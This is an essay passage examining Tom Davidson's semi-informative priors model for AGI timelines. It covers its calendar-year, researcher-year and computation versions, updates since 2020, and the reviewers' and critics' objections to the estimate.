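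| Virtual successes and start of the count | First-trial probability 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 virtual success, from 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 virtual successes, from 1956 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1, from 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1, from 5000 BC, every year counted in full | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 1, from 5000 BC, years weighted by world population | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
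| 1, from 5000 BC, years weighted by world economic growth | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| 1, from 5000 BC, years weighted by growth in French income per person | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |

The reference classes are also relevant to the number of virtual successes, a point Davidson credits to two of his reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. AGI only loosely resembles several of the classes, and the estimates from the first class alone range from 1/300 to 1/50. Both facts favour a low number of virtual successes.

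The table probably exaggerates the effect of choosing 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1. A forecaster who is sure that AGI had roughly a 50% chance in its first century needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100 with one virtual success, and closer to 1/50 with half a virtual success. For this forecaster, switching from one to half lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 8.0%, rather than to 6.4%. The choice matters more for distant dates. With the first-trial probability fixed at 1/100, using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

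The last three rows of the table use Davidson's weights for ancient years. He scales them so that the years from 1956 to 2020 average one trial each. When he weights by population, for example, a year with half that period's average world population counts as half a trial. The years from 5000 BC to 1956 add up to 168 trials by population, 220 by world economic growth and 139 by French income. He chose France because its data go back far enough and it was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. He expects the French figure to be too low, since ancient inventions often increased the population rather than incomes.

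With any of these weights, starting the count in ancient times rules out high forecasts. Even Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 gives only 5% to 7% by 2036, compared with 20% if the count starts in 1956.

If the start moves to 5000 BC and the first-trial probability stays at 1/300, the implied chance of AGI in the century after 1956 also falls, from 25% to 19% with the French weights. A forecaster who still believes the 25% figure has to raise the first-trial probability, which returns the chance of AGI by 2036 to 4.2%.

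A later start date raises the estimate only when the first-trial probability is high. Counting from 2000 raises the chance by 2036 from 12% to 19% if the first-trial probability is 1/50, but leaves it at 1.5% if it is 1/1000. After allowing for both inputs, Davidson widens his preferred range for 2036 from 1.5–9% to 1–10% and keeps his central estimate at about 4%.

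## What changes when progress is counted in researchers or computing power?

The calculations so far treat each calendar year as one trial, so 1957 counts as much as 2019, when 22,400 people published AI research, by one estimate Davidson cites. They don't use the yearly figures for researchers and computation that the forecaster in isolation also receives. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of a trial. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8% if trials measure research effort, and to 15% if they measure computation. His headline figure is a weighted average that draws on all three definitions.

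### Why the unit is a percentage

Davidson rejected the obvious unit of effort, one researcher working for one year. The number of AI researchers has grown exponentially, so a fixed chance of success per researcher-year would put most of the probability of AGI into a period of about 20 years. The forecaster would also learn almost nothing from failure. After a thousand years of growing effort without AGI, they would still think it as likely as ever to arrive in the next year, because each year would bring enough new trials to offset all the earlier failures.

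He uses a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years so far. Going from 1,000 to 1,010 is one trial, and so is going from 100,000 to 101,000. His argument for this unit starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is below zero, earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas, and each new one takes more work.

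Davidson adds two assumptions. The first is that φ is less than 1. If φ were 1, a growing number of researchers would make technology improve at an ever faster percentage rate, but in the twentieth century technology's growth rate stayed roughly constant while research effort grew exponentially. The second is that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

Solving the equation shows that A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. If φ is 0.5, for example, A is proportional to the square of R, so each 1% rise in R raises A by 2.01%. The percentage depends on φ, but for any given φ below 1 it is the same for every 1% rise in R. So by the second assumption, every 1% rise in R has the same chance of producing AGI.

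The second assumption is harder to defend, because one could equally assume that each absolute increase in A has the same chance of producing AGI. Each further 1% of progress would then be more likely to produce AGI than the one before. Davidson doubts this because his impression is that major breakthroughs don't become more frequent in that way. His uncertainty about how much research AGI will take also spans several factors of ten, and measuring progress in percentages spreads the probability across that whole range.

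With this unit, faster growth means more trials a year. A total that grows by 4.3% a year produces about four trials a year, and one that grows by 11% produces between ten and eleven. If the growth rate is steady, so is the number of trials per year, and the forecast behaves like one based on calendar years, but with more trials in each year.

### Counting researcher-years

The first-trial probability of 1/300 came from the record of other research fields, so it should fit a field that grows at a typical rate. Davidson chooses the first-trial probability for the new unit so that both versions give the same result for a field growing at that rate. He then uses the growth rate of AI research instead.

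He uses 4.3% a year as the typical rate, which is the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. He uses 11% for AI. The *AI Index 2019*, an annual collection of statistics on the field, found that the yearly number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose from 10,319 to 88,429 in 20 years, or 11.4% a year.

A year of 11% growth contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year of 4.3% growth. The 64 years to the end of 2020 therefore count as about 159 typical years, and the next 16 as about 40. With the same 299 virtual failures as before, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

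40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8.0%.

Davidson's own table has 7.9%, and the same shortcut reproduces his other results, which appear below.

| Unit of effort | Calendar-year first-trial probability of 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years, if AI research grows by 3% a year | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 11% |
| Researcher-years, 7% growth | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% | 14% |
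| Researcher-years, 11% growth | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% | 16% |
| Researcher-years, 16% growth | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% | 17% |
| Researcher-years, 21% growth | 5.3% | 11% | 16% | 17% |

His low estimate of 2% assumes a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and 7% growth, and his high estimate of 15% assumes a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 16% growth.

Faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials, so it has little effect on the forecast when the first-trial probability is high. Growth of 21% more than triples the forecast for a first-trial probability of 1/1000, but raises the forecast for 1/50 only from 12% to 17%. The 20% ceiling from the calendar-year version still applies as long as the growth rate is constant and the count starts in 1956.

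The increase from 4% to 8% depends on which growth rate Davidson treats as typical. Ideally this would be the average for the fields behind the eleven successes, but he used the national total, which a few large fields can dominate while smaller ones grow faster. Using 8.6%, the upper end for individual fields in the same data, lowers the central estimate to 5.1% and removes about three-quarters of the increase.

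How fast the number of AI researchers is growing is uncertain too. His sources give growth rates from 3%, for AI publications over the previous ten years, to 21%, for attendance at the largest conferences between 2011 and 2018. None of them measures the number of researchers directly. If each researcher began to publish more papers, for example, publications would grow faster than the number of researchers.

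A recent acceleration would matter less than one might expect. If the number of researchers had grown by 11% a year until 2020 and by 16% a year since, total researcher-years would take years to start growing at 16%, because the total includes all the earlier work. Compared with 16% growth throughout, there would be fewer past failures but also fewer new trials, and the two effects roughly cancel.

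The start date and the number of virtual successes matter more here than with calendar years, because there are more failures to count. Starting in 2000 raises the central estimate from 8% to 10% and the high one from 15% to 25%. Using half a virtual success lowers them to about 6% and 9%. Davidson takes both possibilities seriously and leaves his estimates unchanged, but a reader who accepts only one of them should adjust the estimates accordingly.

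### Counting computation

For computation, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop a single AI system. A system developed with less computation than the record adds no trial, however capable it is. Davidson would have preferred to use the total for all AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast.

To set the first-trial probability, he needs an exchange rate, X, between research and computation. One doubling of total researcher-years has the same chance of producing AGI as X doublings of the largest amount of computation. He estimates X from OpenAI's analysis of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. If researcher-years grew by 11% a year, they doubled about once in that time, so X is about 5.5.

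Davidson uses X = 5 for his central estimate and also tries 1 and 10. He concedes that the isolated forecaster should not know the ImageNet result. The true value of X may also be higher, since the test doesn't capture some of researchers' contributions, such as new designs for AI systems.

When X is 5, computation is a weak substitute for research, but it raises the forecast because it grows so quickly. The calculation is easiest to follow in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

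The count of computing power starts with the computation that $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million, or 6.7 orders of magnitude more than $1. That run therefore used 17.7 orders of magnitude more computation than $1 bought in 1956, and AGI had not been developed.

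Davidson expects the price to fall by another two orders of magnitude by 2036, and makes two assumptions about spending:

- The conservative assumption is that the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million. Spending had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, so this allows for a sharp slowdown. With the fall in price, it adds 3.3 orders of magnitude of computation.
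- The aggressive assumption is $100 billion, from the high end of a tentative forecast by Cotra, and it adds 6.3. He thinks developers would spend that much only if earlier systems had proved profitable.

The virtual failures need converting to the same unit. At typical growth of 4.3%, 299 years would multiply total researcher-years by about 5.5 orders of magnitude. With X at 5, that is worth about 27 orders of magnitude of computation. If m is the number of orders of magnitude still to come by 2036, the chance of AGI is

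m/(27 + 17.7 + m).

This gives 3.3/48, or 7%, on the conservative path and 6.3/51, or 12%, on the aggressive one. Davidson doesn't state the formula, but these results are close to the 7.0% and 13% in his tables. (The heading of his second table repeats "$100 million" by mistake. Its results are for $100 billion.) The two paths average about 10%.

The choice of X matters most to people who thought AGI would be difficult. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and the aggressive path, raising X from 1 to 10 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 15% to 3.1%. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the same change lowers it only from 26% to 20%.

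### Estimates from biology and a later start

The formula leaves a large chance that AGI needs far more computation than anyone could use. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in the course of animal evolution performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 17.5 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's training run. Even if developers used that much, the formula would give AGI only about a 28% chance. Davidson tries three hypotheses that relate AGI to amounts of computation in biology:

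- The lifetime learning hypothesis gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, which he puts at 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The evolutionary hypothesis gives AGI a 50% chance by the time a training run reaches 10⁴¹ FLOP.
- The brain debugging hypothesis rules out AGI until developers can run a system as large as the brain for two weeks to find its faults, which takes about 10²¹ FLOP.

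The first two hypotheses can set the first-trial probability, and the third can set the start date. Davidson combines the second and third into what he calls the evolutionary anchor. He starts counting failures at 10²¹ FLOP and gives AGI an even chance over the next 20 orders of magnitude. GPT-3 used about 300 times the starting amount, so only 2.5 orders of magnitude count as failures, instead of 17.7. On the conservative path, the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%, and on the aggressive path it becomes 22%.

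He also tries a log-uniform distribution, which spreads probability evenly across 20 orders of magnitude instead of using trials. Each gets 4%, and the other 20% goes to amounts beyond 10⁴¹ FLOP. Once he rules out the lowest amounts based on GPT-3, each remaining order of magnitude has about 4.5%.

| Method | AGI by 2036 with $100 million spending | With $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, with X at 5 and 1/300 | 7.0% | 13% |
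| Lifetime learning, counted from 1956 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor, counted from 10²¹ FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform, from 10²¹ FLOP | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

Davidson weights the four methods equally and the two spending paths equally, which produces his central estimate of 15%. Methods with a late start get half of the weight and account for most of the rise from 10%. His range is 2% to 25%.

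These estimates fit poorly with the thought experiment. Davidson says the isolated forecaster must ignore estimates of how much computation AGI needs, but three of the four methods rely on them. He admits that these methods depart "somewhat from the spirit of the report" and says he doesn't literally believe any of the hypotheses. He keeps the methods because their results are broadly similar to those from the exchange rate. The agreement is loose, since the evolutionary anchor gives nearly twice the exchange-rate figure on both spending paths.

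### The computation that developers have used since 2020

The conservative path allowed for training runs to grow from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2036. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 was the largest known model in September 2025, according to *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question the RAND Forecasting Initiative put to forecasters that month. Developers had therefore covered 3.2 of the path's 3.3 orders of magnitude of growth eleven years before 2036.

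Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, nearly five times the $100 million that Davidson's conservative budget allowed for 2036. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on public statements by xAI that are often vague. If these figures are right, a dollar bought about 16 times as much computation for Grok 4 as for GPT-3. The price of computation had therefore fallen by about 1.2 of the two orders of magnitude that Davidson expected by 2036.

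The next table shows what remains, using Davidson's methods and assuming that nobody has built AGI. The figures are calculated from the estimates above, and Davidson did not publish them.

| | Up to the $100 million path for 2036 | Up to the $100 billion path |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude left after Grok 4 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| AGI by 2036, exchange rate with X at 5 and 1/300 | 0.2% | 6% |
| AGI by 2036, evolutionary anchor | 0.4% | 11% |

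The left-hand column is so low only because developers have almost reached the limit it assumes. Anyone using this version now needs a new forecast of spending. The fact that AGI has not yet arrived is only weak evidence against the model, because the exchange-rate version gave it only about a 7% chance of arriving between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

The aggressive path could also end early. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, growth would cover the remaining 3.1 orders of magnitude in about four and a half years from Grok 4. But longer training runs have provided about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that an end to the trend toward longer runs could slow growth after 2027.

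The largest single run has also become a poorer guide to how much computation the field uses. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computation than its predecessor in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If later training did not make up the difference, GPT-5 did not add a trial to Davidson's count. Grok 4 remains the largest run on Epoch AI's list, though developers often keep such figures secret. Meanwhile, total spending has kept rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The total Davidson wanted to measure can therefore grow quickly without adding to his count.

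### Combining the versions

With a third of the weight on each definition of a trial, the average is 8%, with a range of 1.5% to 16%. Davidson thinks the weights should also depend on how well each version predicted that AGI would not be built by 2020. He uses a hyperprior, which assigns starting weights to the versions and updates them with Bayes' rule. Versions that gave AGI by 2020 a high probability lose weight to those that gave it a lower one.

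Davidson at first thought that updating the weights on different possibilities was optional, but an example changed his mind. Alex has a button that either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, and he gives each possibility 50%. If he never changes those weights, he puts the chance of a sound at 25% on every press. That implies a 58% chance of hearing a sound within three presses, even though he is 50% sure that the button never makes one. To be consistent, he has to become more confident after each silent press that the button never makes a sound.

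The effect is large if one version gave AGI a high probability of arriving early. The exchange-rate version with X at 1 and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave AGI about a 76% chance of arriving by 2020. In one of Davidson's tests, this version starts with half the weight, and the central calendar-year version has the other half. Because AGI had not arrived by 2020, the exchange-rate version's share falls from 50% to 23%, which lowers the combined forecast for 2036 on the aggressive path from 13% to 8.3%. The evolutionary anchor, under which hardly any trials had failed, gains weight in the same test.

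One of the rival hypotheses is that AGI is impossible, and every year of failure makes it more likely. If this hypothesis starts with a weight of 20% and the central calendar-year version has the other 80%, its weight rises to 23% by 2020 and the forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, its weight would rise to 67%. Davidson finds such a large shift implausible and considers this a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20. He also gives the hypothesis slightly more weight to allow for the possibility that AGI has so many independent parts that a century of effort would have almost no chance of success.

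He chose the starting weights below by intuition. The other inputs in his low and high cases mostly push the result in the same direction, so he considers both cases quite extreme.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar-year trials | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-year trials | 30% | 30% | 40% |
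| Weight on computation trials | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Start of the count | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% later | 20% on 1956, 80% later |
| Yearly growth in AI research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Most expensive training run by 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5.3% | 20% | 35% |

The rounded results are 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

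The formulas above approximately reproduce the central figure for 2036. Half of the computation weight goes to the evolutionary anchor, and this reconstruction gives the other half to the exchange-rate version with X = 5. Spending $1 billion adds 4.3 orders of magnitude.

| Version | Starting weight | Chance it gave to no AGI by the end of 2020 | Weight after 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
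| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 32% | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8.0% |
| Computation, exchange rate | 15% | 61% | 12% | 8.8% |
| Computation, evolutionary anchor | 15% | 89% | 17% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The weights after 2020 are the starting weights, each multiplied by the number in the next column, then rescaled to add up to 100%. The average forecast under those weights is a little over 7%, close to Davidson's 7.5%.

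The evolutionary anchor is a biological estimate that the isolated forecaster would not have. It starts with 15% of the weight but contributes 2.8 percentage points, almost two-fifths of the total. If its weight went to the exchange-rate version instead, the forecast would be about 5.8%.

For 2100, Davidson assumes that growth in AI research falls to 4.3% a year after 2036, that spending on the largest run stops rising, and that the price of computation halves every two and a half years. Research could hardly keep growing at its recent 12.9% a year, since that would mean about 360 million AI researchers by 2100, or roughly 5% of today's world population. With Davidson's assumptions, the same reconstruction gives 19%, compared with his 20%.

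The central 8% is a forecast from the end of 2020. Davidson also calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by the end of 2025. Extending the reconstruction to the end of 2026, assuming Grok 4 is still the largest training run, gives about 3% if the most expensive run by 2036 costs $1 billion and just under 5% if it costs $100 billion. The forecast falls mainly because fewer years and fewer orders of magnitude remain.

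## How far can the resulting probability be trusted?

Davidson's 8% does not reflect what AI research has achieved, as he told forum readers in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*. Anyone who wants to act on the number has to add evidence about how capable current systems are and how fast they are improving, which may move the probability far from 8%.

### Adding the missing evidence

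Bayes' rule is easiest to apply using odds, which are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. A probability of 8% is odds of 0.08/0.92, or 0.087. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the probability of the evidence if AGI will arrive by 2036, divided by the probability of the evidence if it won't arrive by then. If the evidence is ten times as likely in the first case, the odds rise to 0.87, a probability of about 47%.

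The factor of ten is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true factor. The table applies it and other made-up factors to Davidson's central estimate and to both ends of his range.

| Chance of AGI by 2036 before the evidence | Factor of 1/3 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 9% | 23% |
| 8% | 2.8% | 21% | 47% | 72% |
| 18% | 6.8% | 40% | 69% | 87% |

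Two people who both accept the 8% prior can reach final probabilities of 3% and 72% because they update it by different factors. Davidson's method can't determine which factor is right.

Suppose an AI system completes a long and difficult task in 2026. One forecaster thinks this had an 80% chance of happening if AGI is less than ten years away, but only an 8% chance if AGI is much further off. For this forecaster, the result multiplies the odds that AGI is less than ten years away by ten. Another forecaster agrees about the 80% but thinks such a system had a 40% chance of appearing even if AGI is far away. The odds then only double, which raises a starting probability of 8% to 15%. The two forecasters agree about what the system did but disagree about how surprising it would be if AGI were still distant, and there is no set of past cases to consult.

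A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence more than once. If one stronger model raises the scores on a dozen tests, multiplying by three for each test counts a single improvement twelve times. Part of that improvement comes from larger training runs, which Davidson's computation-based versions already include.

The starting probability has also changed. In the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson said the 8% would fall to about 4% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2028. If we count Grok 4's training run and cap spending at $1 billion, it is already down to about 3% at the end of 2026. Multiplying the odds by ten raises 3% to 24%, and reaching 47% takes a factor of about 28.

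### Which way does the evidence point?

In 2021 Davidson thought the state of AI made AGI less likely in the next few years than his prior implied. He said no system came close to a person at tasks such as being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research. Progress was fast, but didn't seem fast enough to close such gaps within a few years.

Other evidence, including surveys of experts and Cotra's report, favoured higher probabilities for the coming decades. He thought economics could point either way. Income per person in the United States has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that AI will suddenly speed it up. But several models fitted to the very long history of world output predict much faster growth this century.

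Since then, some public measurements have risen sharply. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though METR later cut its figures for recent models by up to 20%. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The best system scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

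Results on open-ended work are weaker. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Scientific research was on Davidson's list in 2021, so a sceptic can accept the test scores and still say they would be unsurprising if AGI were far away. But a factor below one, which Davidson defended for the near term in 2021, is much harder to defend now that time horizons have risen from minutes to hours.

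Davidson's remarks about other technologies suggest that this kind of evidence should often outweigh the prior. He answered the objection that his method would give too much probability to absurd events, such as the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone, by saying that such cases call for different inputs. No serious scientific field is looking for the philosopher's stone, people searched for it for a very long time without success, and it may well be impossible, whereas the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible.

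He added that the method is of little use for events with clear precursors. Anyone can rule out a Mars colony in the near future, because nobody has made the necessary preparations. He would use the method to forecast when unambiguous signs of a coming colony will appear, and use other methods to forecast the date of the colony itself. If AGI also has visible precursors, the same advice applies, and a forecaster should look for them before consulting the record since 1956.

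### Has anyone built AGI already?

The only fact about results that the isolated forecaster receives is that nobody has built AGI. Hardly anyone would have disputed this in 2021. In September 2026 the newspaper Expansión ran a report headlined *AGI has arrived*, in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, on which it scored 99.9% when the testers ran it with OpenAI-designed software features for managing its context. The ARC Prize Foundation, which ran the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

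A high score on puzzles is far from enough to meet Davidson's definition. But people could disagree about how many failures his phrase "virtually any cognitive task" allows, and nobody has a complete list of cognitive tasks to check.

The method requires a yes or no for each year on whether AGI exists. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI already exists, and otherwise accepts the method's 3% estimate, should put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 10% + 90% × 3%, or about 13%. Most of that 13% comes from a judgment about the present, which the method treats as a known fact.

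One remedy is to define the milestone by a test that anyone can check. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss an example from the forecasting website Metaculus in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Metaculus users put a 96% chance on "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96%, but they think the definition is so diluted that the forecast means little for policy. Davidson's milestone would matter far more to a grantmaker, but it is much harder to tell when somebody has reached it.

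### Three commissioned reviews

Three sets of academics reviewed Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* before publication: the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who studies reasoning under uncertainty; the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser; and the economist Robin Hanson. The report links to their reviews of the draft, which had a central estimate of about 7%.

Halpern called the work the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate the date of AGI. He thought Davidson's number was probably as reasonable as any other if the goal was a single number, but he said he wouldn't bet money on the conclusions.

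His main objection was to summing up the uncertainty in one probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin. After ten heads in a row, the first person still says 1/2, while the second, using Laplace's rule, says 11/12. The initial 1/2 doesn't show how little the second person knew or how much new evidence should change their estimate.

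Davidson's average also hides differences between the versions of the forecast behind it. After updating on the failure to develop AGI by 2020, his central case puts roughly 13% of its weight on AGI being impossible and about 17% on a version that gives AGI a 16% chance by 2036. The remaining versions give between 4% and about 11%. A forecaster who was certain that 7% was the right figure would report almost the same probability. But evidence for the 16% version would raise Davidson's average without changing the other forecaster's figure.

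Halpern wanted to keep the separate probabilities, each with its own weight, and to choose between actions with a rule that limits regret. Davidson replied that averaging the probabilities is fine for anyone who picks the action with the best expected result, but conceded that it is wrong for some other rules. He had wanted to begin with the simplest version. Comparing the rules would have been a much more ambitious project, requiring a list of possible actions and the value of each for different arrival dates.

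*Should you go with your best guess?* also argues for representing beliefs with a set of distributions instead of precise probabilities. It concedes that somebody has to choose the boundary of the set and that any exact boundary is partly arbitrary, but maintains that a single precise number is even more arbitrary. Davidson's range of 1% to 18% is partly arbitrary in this way, because its ends depend on the inputs he found plausible. Halpern complained that Davidson never said how confident he was that the ranges were correct.

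Halpern also worried that Davidson had missed relevant factors. He suspected that Davidson had found more of them the longer he worked, and guessed that ten clever people would find more still. For example, a government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed to have made a breakthrough, to stop it from getting AGI first. If AGI needs three breakthroughs in sequence, the inputs have to change after each one. Davidson does model sequences of steps, but Halpern thought such changes over time deserved much more attention.

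Davidson acknowledged that he had probably left out some unknown considerations, and said readers should treat his results as one perspective on the question. These omissions could plausibly shift the forecast either way, since a ban would delay AGI and an unexpected breakthrough would bring it forward. They therefore justify a wider range but don't show whether to move the central figure.

Hájek and Strasser called the final probability a nice summary of Davidson's conclusion but objected to its precision. The draft they read gave 7.3%, and they thought the decimal place was too precise for a vague question with vague inputs and so many subjective choices. They recommended a wider range. They also suggested, more radically, that evidence this poor might not justify any exact probability.

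Davidson's range covers several precise probabilities, and he thinks a reasonable person could hold any of them. On the more radical view, a reasonable person would have only an imprecise belief, such as "somewhere between 1% and 18%". The published report rounds the central figure to 8%, which removes the decimal place but doesn't answer the radical view, because Davidson still combines everything into one number.

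In his reply to Hájek and Strasser, Davidson also returned to the objection that AI research is not a series of equal trials.

### Hanson's objection to the early years

Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by remarking that in an ideal mathematical paper, a reader who trusts the author can learn the assumptions and conclusions from the first pages. In other papers, the key assumptions are scattered throughout, and the reader has to search for them.

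Hanson's main criticism was that the framework leaves out too many important details for this purpose. Davidson's curve is highest in the first year. If the true distribution is low at first and highest somewhere in the middle, the two curves can have the same median date and still give very different probabilities for the earliest dates. Hanson was more comfortable using such a simple model for medians, and regretted that the report's main results were about the early, low-probability part of the curve.

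Two distributions with the same median can give very different probabilities, as an extreme example shows. Davidson's central calendar-year version has a median of 299 years from 1956 and gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 100 years gives about 0.5%. Both figures assume that AGI had not arrived by 2020.

In the published report, Davidson answers this kind of example by rejecting bell curves, because they make a forecaster increasingly confident of success in the coming year as failures continue, even after 500 years of failure. He also argues that someone who knows as little as the isolated forecaster has no reason to think success is unusually likely or unlikely between 2020 and 2036.

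Davidson's claim that other reasonable curves would stay within a factor of two applies only to curves that keep the 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years. The bell curve gives only about 2% for that century, so the claim doesn't cover it. The disagreement is then about which judgment a forecaster should trust. Someone with a firm view about the first century will get an answer near Davidson's from most reasonable curves, but Hanson's warning fully applies to someone whose only firm view is about the median, who can't say much about 2036.

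Hanson's objection is the most damaging of the three for a grantmaker, because funding decisions can depend on the early part of the probability curve. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky justified prioritizing AI by estimating at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

### Do the reviews count against using the estimate?

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker within the FTX Foundation, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of the risks from AI. Nick Beckstead, who had prompted Davidson's report, was working there by then. Karnofsky had written that he thought this century might be the most important in history, and that this view had held up under scrutiny in Open Philanthropy's reports.

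The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that many of the reviewers disagreed strongly with the reports. Nostalgebraist judged all three reviews of the semi-informative priors report to be strongly negative, meaning that anyone who agreed with them wouldn't base decisions on its reasoning the way Karnofsky and Beckstead did. Nostalgebraist argued that if critical reviews by experts had changed nothing, other experts had little reason to enter the contest.

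Davidson replied that the quoted passages didn't support this reading. Halpern, Hájek and Strasser had criticised the precision of the number and the use of a single probability. They hadn't said that the estimate was too high or too low, or that people should worry less about advanced AI. He also thought the reviews were more positive overall than the quotations suggested.

The texts support Davidson on the direction of the estimate. Halpern offered no other figure and found this one as reasonable as any, and Hájek and Strasser asked for a wider range but not a lower one. But nostalgebraist has a good case on the use of the estimate. Halpern said he had very little confidence in any of the numbers, and he called the failure to connect them to decisions the big gap in the paper. A funder who agreed with him wouldn't act on a comparison of 8% with a 10% threshold.

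Such a funder would not necessarily do less about AI, because Halpern's preferred rule can favour preparing for AGI in cases where averaging the probabilities would not. Davidson's defence also has a gap. He named Halpern, Hájek and Strasser but not Hanson, whose objection went beyond precision to whether the model could give a reliable answer for early dates at all.

The exchange also covered the 2021 report on explosive growth, whose reviewers did dispute the direction. The economist Dietrich Vollrath put the probability of explosive growth at practically zero, and another economist, Ben Jones, thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely. Davidson acknowledged that both gave much lower probabilities than he did, but pointed out that Jones had also praised the report as balanced and clear. Davidson took the reviews as a sign that he had understood the main considerations, even though some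 experts still disagreed.

### Can any estimate of this kind convince a sceptic?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than the reviewers. They argue that there are only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability, and that all three fail for the risk of human extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is by induction from past cases. Car insurers can use the accident records of similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different group might change their estimate by 20%. There is no comparable record for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent system or to lose control of it.

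The second basis for a probability is deduction from a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency. Nobody has such a model for technological progress or governance. Some forecasters have tried to derive the computation needed for AGI from that of the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor count these attempts as deduction, but call the assumptions behind them far more tenuous than those about asteroids.

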